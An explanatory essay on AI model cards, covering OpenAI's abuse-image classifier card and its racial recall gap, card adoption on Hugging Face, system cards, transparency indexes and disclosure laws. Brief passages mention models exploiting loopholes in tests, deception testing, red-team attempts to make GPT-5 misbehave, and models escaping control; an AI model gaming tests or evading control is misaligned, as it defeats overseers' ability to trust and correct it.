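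OpenAI can enforce some limits on use by refusing access to organisations that have no way to review flagged images. Approval shows that an organisation can review flags, but it doesn't guarantee that someone looks at each one. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends human review of high-confidence or severe flags. The guide also warns against using OpenAI's general moderation service in place of a dedicated CSAM detector, because the service's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text.

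The classifier also returns a signal for whether an image may be AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, no other widely available classifier has one. The signal could help investigators decide which cases to examine first, although an AI-generated image can still depict a real child.

### The data and NCMEC's role

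NCMEC helped to design, train and evaluate the classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that the partnership let OpenAI use data from past cases under controlled access. OpenAI has a far stronger reason to withhold these images than the usual commercial reasons, so outsiders will have to rely on its description of them.

The card has a section on deduplication, the removal of repeated images, which matters because abuse images circulate in many slightly different copies. If one copy were in the training data and another in the test data, the classifier could label the second correctly by memorizing the first, and its test score would be a poor measure of how well it works on new images.

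Past cases may also be an easier test than real uploads. ROOST says that a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, and that the hotlines' figures reflect what companies detect and report, which can differ from the true volume of abuse. If many of NCMEC's cases began with an automated detector, its files will contain few of the kinds of images that detectors tend to miss. A classifier could therefore have higher recall on those files than on a real website. Including cases from other sources in the test set, such as victims' reports or police investigations, would reduce this problem.

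### Results by race and age

OpenAI reported results by estimated age, race and sex. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups.

Part of this gap could be chance. The smallest group that could produce a recall that rounds to 61.3% is 31 images, of which the classifier would have caught 19. With 31 images, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 76%, and even the top of that range is lower than the result for any other group. With 300 images, it would run from about 56% to 67%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the size of the gap would be very uncertain if the group had close to 31 images.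 Both intervals assume that the images are independent, so the uncertainty would be greater if many came from the same few cases.

Rodriguez and colleagues note that the racial tags use US categories, which don't measure physical traits, so a breakdown by skin tone might be closer to what affects the model. The training data may have had too few images of Black children, or the groups may have differed in some other way, such as the share of images that were AI-generated. Rodriguez and colleagues expect OpenAI to investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. They think other classifiers probably have similar biases, but nobody can check because the other suppliers don't publish cards.

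Until OpenAI fixes the gap, a website could lower its threshold for all images. This would catch more abuse of Black children, but its reviewers would also have to look at more harmless images. Lowering it only for images of Black children would create less work, but the website would have to estimate the race of everyone in its users' photographs, which many users would reasonably object to.

ROOST adds that OpenAI reported weaker results for images of the youngest children and had not yet tested the classifier on video. Separate results for age and race don't show how well the classifier works on images of very young Black children.

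### Test results and real uploads

OpenAI tested the classifier "offline", on images set aside for the purpose, and "online", on images that users had uploaded. A section of the card explains that precision can look very different in the two settings because of the base rate, the share of images that really are abusive.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These rates and the numbers of images in the table are invented. Half the images in the developer's test set are abusive, while a website receives 10 million images, of which 1,000 are abusive.

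| | Test set | Website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All images | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Abusive images | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 4,500 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 99.9% | 8.3% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but on the website roughly 11 in every 12 flags are wrong, because harmless images outnumber abusive ones by about 10,000 to one. A website that had seen only the 99.9% figure might report every flagged user to the authorities, accusing mostly innocent people of a very serious crime. If it knew about the 8.3%, it would have reviewers check the flags first, which would take about 30 hours at ten seconds per image.

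Reducing false positives greatly improves precision at such a low base rate. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless images and still caught 900 abusive ones, it would make about 1,000 wrong flags and its precision would be 47%.

OpenAI's main result on real uploads compares the new classifier with the tool OpenAI was already using. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America also reports that the flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second result follows from the first, because if 52% as many flags include the same number of abusive images, each flag is 1.9 times as likely to be right. In the illustration, the website would have about 5,700 flags instead of 10,900, and precision would rise from 8% to 16%.

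That is an improvement for reviewers, who would see far fewer private family photographs, but it doesn't show how much abuse the classifier misses. Two tools can find the same number of abusive images and both miss many others. A company would learn about those only by having people examine a sample of the images that neither tool flagged.

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America reports one result from each.

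| Partner | Result | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI, a video-making service | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to action |
| SafetyKit, a content-review company | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one kind of material |

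These results measure different things, so ranking them would be a mistake. The figure from invideo AI depends on its rules for banning people as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit's result covers only drawings and animations, and does not include how many harmless drawings the classifier flagged.

Two things could explain why fal's result is higher than the 8% in the illustration. First, fal counted only high-confidence flags. Second, abusive images may be more common on a service where people generate images. With the invented error rates above, precision would reach 72% if about one image in 350 were abusive, compared with one in 10,000 on the imaginary website. Operators of an ordinary photo-sharing site shouldn't expect to match fal's figure.

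### Objections to publishing

Some people who work in child safety worry that a card will help offenders avoid detection. François and colleagues compare this worry with the debate in computer security, where most experts think that relying on secrecy does more harm than good because attackers find weaknesses anyway. The usual alternative is "defence in depth", which combines several safeguards so that getting past one isn't enough. On a website, these could include hash matching, a classifier, user reports and human review.

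The comparison is only partly convincing. A software company can often repair a flaw before publishing it, but a developer may need months and new data to retrain a classifier. There is a good case for telling approved customers about some weaknesses first and leaving the details off the public card. But the results OpenAI published are averages over large categories. A website can see from a recall of 61.3% for one group that it needs other safeguards, but an offender can't use that figure to work out whether the classifier will miss a particular image. A developer can publish averages like this and keep the individual failures private.

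Companies also fear criticism and legal liability. Rodriguez and colleagues answer that concealing a risk doesn't remove it, and that nobody can compare systems if suppliers keep their results secret. This is a good reason for the public to want cards, but it does little to reassure companies. Anyone can now quote OpenAI's published racial gap against it, while a competitor that keeps a larger gap secret avoids that criticism. If large customers or regulators required the same figures from every supplier, publishing them would no longer put a company at a disadvantage.

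Both ROOST and Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed the card, which may offset some of the criticism. Neither is disinterested, however. ROOST connected the classifier to Coop, its free software for reviewing and reporting harmful content, in time for the launch. François, Mitchell and Matias, who co-wrote the response in November, had also signed the call in April. Their approval still deserves some weight because they drew attention to the card's worst result.

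Another objection is that suppliers have no common benchmark, so readers can't put a published figure in context. A benchmark is hard to build because the images are illegal to possess, labelling them takes experts, and new kinds of abuse keep appearing. François and colleagues describe a "tragedy of first movers", in which every supplier waits for another to publish imperfect results first. They recommend that suppliers publish whatever tests they have done and explain the limitations. OpenAI did roughly this, and in its card it calls for shared, independent benchmarks. Coop puts a little pressure on suppliers by displaying a model card for every outside detector it connects to, with empty fields where the supplier has provided nothing.

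### Secure evaluation servers

François and colleagues also suggest a way to build a common benchmark without sharing any images:

1. A trusted organisation, such as NCMEC or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, collects verified images and keeps them on a secure server.
2. A developer submits a classifier to the server but never receives the images.
3. The server runs the classifier and calculates its results by type of content, demographic group and origin of the image.
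4. The developer gets the results in a standard format and copies them onto the model card.

Medical researchers already use similar arrangements for patients' records. For CSAM, the organisation would also need a large collection of harmless images, because abusive images can only be used to measure a classifier's recall. These should include difficult cases, such as family photographs from the beach, or the test will underestimate the false positive rate. The organisation would have to limit how often developers submit their models, so that they can't tune a classifier to the test. Developers would have to trust the organisation with a valuable model.

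Test results also depend on who supplies the images. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a classifier trained on Britain's Child Abuse Image Database would perform differently from OpenAI's. If NCMEC provided all the test images, OpenAI's classifier would have an advantage, because it was trained on NCMEC's cases. Images from several countries would make the comparison fairer, but the organisations would first have to agree on definitions and find a lawful way to run the tests.

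ROOST announced in November 2026 that Rebecca Portnoff, its first scientific fellow, would lead a study of the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. The study is meant to provide independent evidence about several tools, which no supplier's card can do. It could show, for example, whether the racial gap in OpenAI's results is unusual. Coop connects to Google's and OpenAI's classifiers, so ROOST works with two suppliers that any useful comparison would have to include. The results will be easier to trust if ROOST publishes its methods and lets an organisation with no stake in either product run the tests.

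## How far model cards have been adopted

OpenAI's card for its abuse-image classifier was the first of its kind, but some sort of model card is now normal in most of machine learning. Estimates of adoption depend on whether one counts developers who publish a file called a model card, those who fill in its usual sections, or those who report what Mitchell and colleagues asked for. The last group is far smaller than the first.

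### Having a card

On Hugging Face, a card is a text file that the site displays on the model's page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* covers 1.86 million models and reports that 67% of them had a card in 2025. The shortest card was 11 characters long, and the median was about 238 words, perhaps half a page. Mitchell and colleagues had recommended one or two pages.

The share of models with a card has clearly increased since October 2022, when Liang, Rajani and colleagues found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face, or about 43% (*What's documented in AI?*, 2024). (The paper gives 44.2%, which doesn't match its own counts.) But the site has grown so fast that the number of models without a card has also risen, from about 43,000 to more than 600,000.

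Most of the undocumented models probably have hardly any users. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) collected records for 2.9 million Hugging Face models, of which only 97,940 had more than 100 downloads. Coverage is much higher as a share of downloads than as a share of models. In 2022, models with cards already accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) had cards in January 2026.

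### Filling in the sections

Liang and colleagues searched 32,111 model cards for keywords that indicate each of the usual sections. The results are four years old, but they show which sections developers tend to leave out.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
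| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The training section is easy to write because developers know how they trained the model. The limitations section takes more thought, and Hugging Face's user research found that this section and the one on uses were the hardest to write. The software used to train the model apparently generated the environmental section in 542 of the 639 cards that had one.

More recently, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and the metrics used to evaluate it. About 65% covered safety tests, about 60% bias and fairness, and about 20% interpretability, which concerns how a model arrives at its outputs. The paper is inconsistent about how many cards list out-of-scope uses. It gives a figure of roughly 60% but also includes them in a list of items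 said to fall below 50%, and its tables don't resolve the discrepancy.

The two studies' figures do not show that evaluation sections became six times as common between 2022 and 2025. Liang and colleagues covered every card on the site, while Mamirov and colleagues picked 100 that spanned different types and sizes of model. Mamirov and colleagues also counted a topic as present if a card only touched on it, and they found that cards often did no more than mention the safety topics.

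Erfan and colleagues studied the larger recent sample, all 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used a program to turn each model's page into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what went into the model. The program found training datasets for 39% of models, technical limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. It found intended uses for none, which can't be right, since Liang and colleagues found many cards that described the tasks a model was for. The program evidently can't extract some fields, so its other figures may be too low as well. Still, the 17% for limitations shows little sign of progress, since it is almost the same as in 2022 even though these are the more popular models.

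The share of models found to have a licence depends heavily on which models are studied. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models in which 32% specified a licence, 18% reported information about bias and 14% disclosed their training datasets. Erfan and colleagues found licences for 73% of models with more than 100 downloads, and Chae and colleagues found them for 85% of the top 500.

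Popular models have better documentation, up to a point. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites an earlier study that graded cards from 0 to 5 and gave higher grades to the 1,000 most-downloaded models than to the bottom 1,000. Yet within the top 500, Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety and governance terms in its card. These results are compatible because popularity separates models that people use from models that someone uploaded and forgot. Among popular models, the developer's habits matter more. Meta's and Google's cards contained many safety and governance terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

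### Reporting what the 2019 paper asked for

Liang and colleagues also sorted the sentences within each section by topic, which gives a rough idea of how many cards reported what Mitchell and colleagues wanted. Of all cards, 15.4% had an evaluation section, and 26.9% of those sections presented results, so about 4% of all cards had results there. These were mostly single figures for a whole test set, so results by group must have been rarer. About 24% of cards described the training data in their training section. Warnings about misuse appeared in 8.1% of the sections on uses. Some developers may have put this information under other headings, so the true shares could be somewhat higher.

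The newer counts are less direct. In the January 2026 sample, 75.2% of models had safety-specific fields, but the documentation for only 183 of the 500 (37%) contained a term related to harmful bias. Such a term can appear in a general disclaimer, so the share with actual bias results is presumably lower. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing a test or an observed failure. Only 106 models referred to an acceptable use policy.

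They also want cards to cover the influence of other models, which Mitchell and colleagues did not foresee in 2018. A developer may train a model on text that another company's model generated, or use that other model to judge the new model's answers. The new model can then pick up the other model's patterns of refusing requests, and perhaps its blind spots. A card that lists only datasets would not show this influence.

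### Templates and the Model Card Toolkit

A good card takes a lot of work, especially if the developer has to test a model on many subsets of data. To reduce that work, Google released the Model Card Toolkit in July 2020. Fang and Miao (2020), in *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*, describe how a developer uses it:

1. A schema sets out the fields of the card in a format that software can read.
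2. The toolkit looks up the records that Google's training software kept while building the model, and fills in what it can, such as the mix of classes in the data and the model's performance.
3. The developer chooses which metrics and charts to display, including any for parts of the data where the model does worse than average.
4. The developer writes the sections on intended uses, limitations, trade-offs and ethical considerations.
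5. A template turns the result into a web page.

The toolkit filled in the schema automatically only for people who used Google's TensorFlow Extended software, though others could complete it by hand. In principle, the toolkit made the most demanding part of the 2019 format much less work, because it could chart results for every group as easily as for the whole test set. But it needed test data labelled by group, which the smile detector's developers could not find for race or skin type. Developers also chose which charts to include, so they could easily leave out unflattering ones.

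Hugging Face, which Mitchell later joined, uses a simpler card, an ordinary text file with a short header for details such as the licence and language. According to Chae and colleagues, the template's sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional. This format makes cards very easy to create but does little to ensure that developers fill them in. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* finds that when people fine-tune a model, the new model's card tends to be shorter than the original model's and more often consists of template or automatically generated text.

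Templates have not produced a common format either. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names. Information on usage appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. A program that looks for the heading "Intended use" will therefore miss many cards that cover intended use under a different heading, which is another reason to treat the automated counts as approximate.

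A stricter template can at least make omissions visible. NVIDIA's page for Gemma 4, a Google model that NVIDIA also offers, has separate fields for how the testing data were collected, how they were labelled and what they contain. All three read "Undisclosed". A keyword search would count this section as filled in, even though it provides none of this information. The empty answers are still more useful than a card without the fields, because customers can see what to ask for.

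### System cards

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards for their main models, while Google still calls its documents model cards. The original comparison with a food label no longer fits most of these documents. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards, totalling about 476,000 words, for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading and 130 times the length of the median card on Hugging Face.

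Much of the extra length covers risks that a smile detector does not pose. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for five leading models from 2025. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 covered biological and cybersecurity risks, deception, and attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's document for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered the model's inner workings and its tendency to exploit loopholes in tests.

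Companies can also use these cards to revise earlier assessments. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Companies also correct cards after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair of models, dated 9 June, lists changes made two days later, including corrections to figures that had named the wrong model. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to keep cards up to date, and a dated list of corrections does this better than most short cards do.

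Training data get much less space. Anthropic described the data for those June models as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), has one sentence on sources, which lists public data, internally generated data and data that the company has the rights to use. These descriptions would fit almost any large language model. Neither gives enough detail to work out a breakdown by group, which was the 2019 minimum for proprietary data.

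Results by group are also hard to find. SpaceXAI's card has 35 subsections of test results and, judging by their titles, none compares groups of people. Its "multilingual" test covers programming languages. Companies that do test for bias often use BBQ, the stereotype test that OpenAI also ran on gpt-oss-safeguard. BBQ doesn't measure whether a model gives some groups of users worse answers than others.

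Developers have a reasonable excuse for this. A smile detector has one task and a right answer for each photograph, so its developer can count errors for each group. People ask a chatbot for everything from recipes to legal advice, usually without saying who they are. But a developer could ask the same questions in several dialects, or in the English of learners, and compare how many answers are correct. That would come fairly close to what Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, and it would cost little compared with the tests that companies already run.

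Recent model cards do better at describing intended use. SpaceXAI's card warns against letting Grok 4.5 make high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine, law and finance without human oversight, which is specific enough for a hospital to act on. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised more information about training data and intended uses than in earlier cards. But on known limitations and acceptable use, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* only refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. This saves space if nothing has changed, but readers can't tell whether Google checked that the earlier information still applies.

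The cards are also hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues point out that companies run different tests, and that when two companies use the same test, they may run different versions of it or give the model different tools. Readers may therefore be unable to tell which of two models is safer for a particular purpose, even if each card contains dozens of results.

### Late and missing cards

A model card helps people decide whether to use a model only if the card is available when they decide. Several companies promised to publish this kind of information in voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but they have not always done so on time.

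Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google still had not published a model card, a week after saying one was "forthcoming". It also reported that OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the preview. The card was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston, a policy expert quoted by Fortune, called its safety information "meager". Google denied breaking any commitment and said a fuller report would follow once the model was generally available.

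British lawmakers were still complaining in August. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model (Fortune, 2025). That may well be true, but customers can't use those tests to choose a model if they can't read about them.

This dispute was partly about what counts as a release. Google treated Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview, although people were already using it. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of more than 50 cards, has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released that model only as an experiment. A company that can postpone a card by calling a model experimental can easily avoid keeping its promise. A better rule would require the card once outsiders can use the model, even if some results are provisional.

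xAI went further in July 2025 and released Grok 4 without any published safety tests, according to Fortune (2025). The company had signed the Seoul commitments. A year later the delay was much shorter. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that Grok 4.5 came out on 9 July 2026 without a card, and the company's card is dated 14 July.

The most serious recent dispute involved a model whose card had been published. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had written in its safety report that certain extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It told Fortune (2026) that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, though it had also acknowledged that it has no definitive test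 for it. The dispute was about what the company should have done, so publishing the card on time could not resolve it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies instead of individual model cards. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses the sources of its training data, how much computing power it used and how people use the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Their average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above 37 in 2023.

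| Group | Companies | Average score in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The drop of 17 points overstates how much companies changed. Four of the 13 were new to the index, with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the average would be 49, so the newcomers account for about half of the fall. Wan and colleagues also replaced many of the indicators and made others stricter, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information. Participation fell too. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

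Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, which belongs in the first section of a 2019-style card. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, makes it hard to argue that disclosure is impossible for a commercial company. IBM and the other two companies in the top group sell mainly to businesses, which can insist on documentation in a way that individual users can't.

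The choice of questions has a large effect on such scores. In the same month, Mamirov and colleagues published ratings in which xAI scored about 80%, among the best results of any company. It scored 14 out of 100 on the transparency index. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to grade public documents, with 45% of the marks for safety tests and severe risks, which xAI's recent cards covered at length. The index puts much more weight on data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. Neither score measures adherence to the 2019 format well. Results on fairness and bias, which are central to that format, earn at most three marks out of 100 in Mamirov and colleagues' ratings.

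### What laws and public buyers require

The EU's AI Act has made some documentation compulsory. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of new general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. They must also give information to companies that build the models into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, but developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

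The technical documentation resembles a model card without the results. Under Annex XI of the Act, it covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs, and licence. It also covers the source, selection and preparation of the data, methods for detecting biases in them, computing power and energy use. Only developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, must add evaluation results. Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the public summary.

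That summary follows a form from the Commission. Developers list the most important websites they collected text from and give the size of their data in broad bands, which for video are under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to a million hours, and more than a million. Some answers can reveal little. On languages, for example, Google wrote in its summary for Gemma 4 that the data were "representative of the internet in general". A copyright holder might learn something from the list of websites, but a reader trying to anticipate bias against a dialect will learn very little.

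Two relevant California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. One of them, SB 53, covers frontier models, which took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. With each new model, developers must publish a website, a way to contact them, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Large developers, which the California State Assembly describes as those with annual revenues of more than $500 million, must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of the role of outside evaluators. A model card or system card can satisfy these requirements. Developers may redact trade secrets, and violations can carry penalties of up to $1 million each, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

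SB 53 therefore makes it harder to release a large model with no card. But it defines risk as help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed by a model without human oversight, and models that escape control. A developer could comply without reporting that its model worked badly for one group of users.

AB 2013, the other law, is about training data. According to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, it applies to generative AI released since 2022 that Californians can use. Developers must describe the sources or owners of their datasets, the approximate number of data points, and the types of labels. They must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data, whether they bought or licensed any of it, how they cleaned it, and when they collected it. These disclosures are closer to a datasheet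 than to a model card. They don't cover the people who labelled the data, whose views made such a difference to toxicity detectors.

Public buyers can ask for documentation without a new law. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which told federal agencies to request at least four things when they buy a large language model: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report bad outputs. The card should summarise the training process, the known risks and what the developer did about them, and benchmark scores. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memo carries out a presidential order against ideological bias in AI, so it focuses more on political slant than on error rates for different groups. It gives vendors a commercial reason to have a card, though a card with little detail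 might be enough.

The closest legal equivalent to the 2019 format is a US health department rule for certified health-record software. Since January 2025, companies that supply a predictive tool with this software, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, have had to let users see 31 "source attributes" about it.

| Section of the 2019 card | Equivalent in the health rule |
| --- | --- |
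| Intended use | Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions |
| Out-of-scope uses | Tasks, situations and populations to avoid, plus known risks and limitations |
| Training data | Criteria for including patients, how well the data represent different groups, and how relevant they are to the place of use |
| Evaluation data | Source of any outside test data, who ran the test, and which groups the data represent |
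| Quantitative analyses | Measures of validity and fairness, on the developer's own test data and on outside data |
| Caveats and recommendations | Plans for monitoring and updating the tool |

In December 2025, the department proposed removing these requirements, which it called "model card" requirements, as part of a broader deregulation. Hospitals could still ask suppliers for the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group might well get it, but a small clinic has much less bargaining power.

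Most abuse detectors fall outside all of these rules. A detector like Detoxify, which only returns scores, is neither a general-purpose model nor a generative one, and it was trained with far less computing power than SB 53's threshold. The rules on language models could apply to a newer detector built on one, for instance if a federal agency bought it to screen public comments. The agency would then have to ask for a card, but the memo's minimum requirements would not oblige the supplier to report how often the detector wrongly flags harmless comments about gay people.

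## Whether cards change what developers and users do

Laws and large customers can make developers publish more cards, but a card reduces harm only if somebody makes a different decision because of it. The usual argument for cards needs six premises, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Premise | Support so far |
| --- | --- |
| The developer finds out the model's limits | One experiment with 16 people, too small to settle the question |
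| The developer reports them truthfully | Plausibility, with incentives pulling the other way |
| The right person reads the card | One trial that counted downloads, with mixed results |
| That person understands it | User studies, which mostly favour short, plain cards over standard ones |
| That person is able to act on it | Plausibility |
| That person does act on it | An experiment with short, accurate labels instead of cards |

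If each premise held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only 26% of the time. The 80% figure is invented to illustrate how a card could usually fail even when each premise is likely to hold. A card can also help without anyone reading it, if a developer finds a fault while running tests for the card and fixes it before release.

### Finding the limits

The shortcut works only if writing a card leads developers to run tests they would otherwise have skipped, but they can also fill in a card with what they already know. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues turned the 2019 proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions and applied them to 132 documents. These were 50 popular Hugging Face cards, 24 cards on the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 company cards, and 30 GitHub descriptions of models that never mentioned model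 cards.

Only four of the 22 kinds of information appeared in more than half of the documents. About 32% described out-of-scope uses and 35% discussed bias or ethics, but fewer than 10% supported that discussion with measurements. One company stated in its card that its developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model. The model would still need to be tested for bias, because a model can learn differences between groups from other information, such as dialect.

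Calling a description a "model card" seems to do little by itself to make it more complete. Hugging Face uses that name for every model's description, yet its cards contained about as much of the recommended information as GitHub descriptions that never used the term. Cards from companies, and from GitHub developers who had chosen the format, were more complete. Those developers may have been more careful to begin with, so the format may not explain why their cards were more complete.

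Bhat and colleagues suspected that most developers write the card too late, after finishing the model. They built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains each one, and links to good examples. It also links each section to the relevant code and warns the user about empty sections before exporting the card.

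To test DocML, researchers recruited 16 people who had shared at least one model before, told all of them about the model card proposal, and randomly gave half of them the tool. Each person received a notebook and a poor, incomplete model card, and had two tasks of about 20 minutes each. In the first, they chose between two models and completed the documentation. In the second, they built a new model from the same data and updated the card.

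Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, compared with none of the eight without it. Two of the three noted that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs. But if three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, all three would end up in the DocML group by chance one time in ten. A technical fault also kept one of the three from opening the tool until the end of the second task. There was no sign that DocML improved accuracy. The card contained three planted errors, and the DocML group corrected nine of a possible 24, while the other group corrected ten.

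The prompts did get people's attention, since six of the eight read the explanations of the sections, so they could plausibly affect what developers write. An effect on what developers test is less certain, and the experiment didn't measure it. Bhat and colleagues also acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to study reminders, because they had just reminded everyone about model cards.

Volunteers may also be unusually receptive. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) argues that earlier studies of responsible-AI tools probably attracted people who already cared about the subject. Its own study tested whether memorable stories about harm get practitioners more involved in identifying risks, and sought out people who don't prioritise such work. DocML would need a test with similar participants, since the developers who most need prompting are the least likely to volunteer.

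### Reporting them truthfully

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) summarises economists' argument for why sellers might voluntarily disclose bad results. If disclosure is free and buyers can verify it, the seller of the best detector publishes its error rates. Buyers then assume that sellers who publish nothing are hiding bad results, so the seller of the second-best detector publishes too, and so on until only the seller of the worst detector stays silent.

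In practice this process often stalls, because sellers pick flattering results or hide bad ones in complicated documents. It is especially likely to stall with model cards, because buyers can rarely verify the figures, and because results by group are missing from so many cards that their absence doesn't make any one developer look suspicious.

An accurate figure can also mislead. After Buolamwini and Gebru published their test of commercial face analysis, IBM ran its own version of the test on an improved product and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Outside researchers measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers to which its system gave a confidence score of at least 99%, while the outside researchers accepted whichever answer the system scored as more likely. A customer whose software also accepted the more likely answer could expect nearly five times the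 error rate IBM reported.

The evidence from other industries is more encouraging, but it mostly concerns disclosure that somebody enforces or checks. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards in health care also changed behaviour, partly for the worse, because some providers responded by selecting their patients. A developer could similarly choose an easier test set.

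### Reaching a reader

Engineers interviewed for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) commonly chose models from companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they trusted those companies to clean their data carefully. An engineer who chooses a model by its maker may never read the limitations section of its card.

Liang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a card affects which model users choose. They selected 42 fairly popular Hugging Face models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the study added a detailed card to each model, which took about 40 minutes per card. The new cards averaged 597 words. The researchers then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

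Researchers added cards to 42 models in two batches, a week apart in November 2022. Downloads rose by about 12% on average, but the increase differed between batches. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the control group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 48%), while the control group's downloads didn't change significantly.

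Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both batches, and a control group should account for a holiday's effect. With so few models, a few unusual ones could also explain the difference between the batches. The trial therefore gives some reason to think that a good card attracts users, but little idea of how many.

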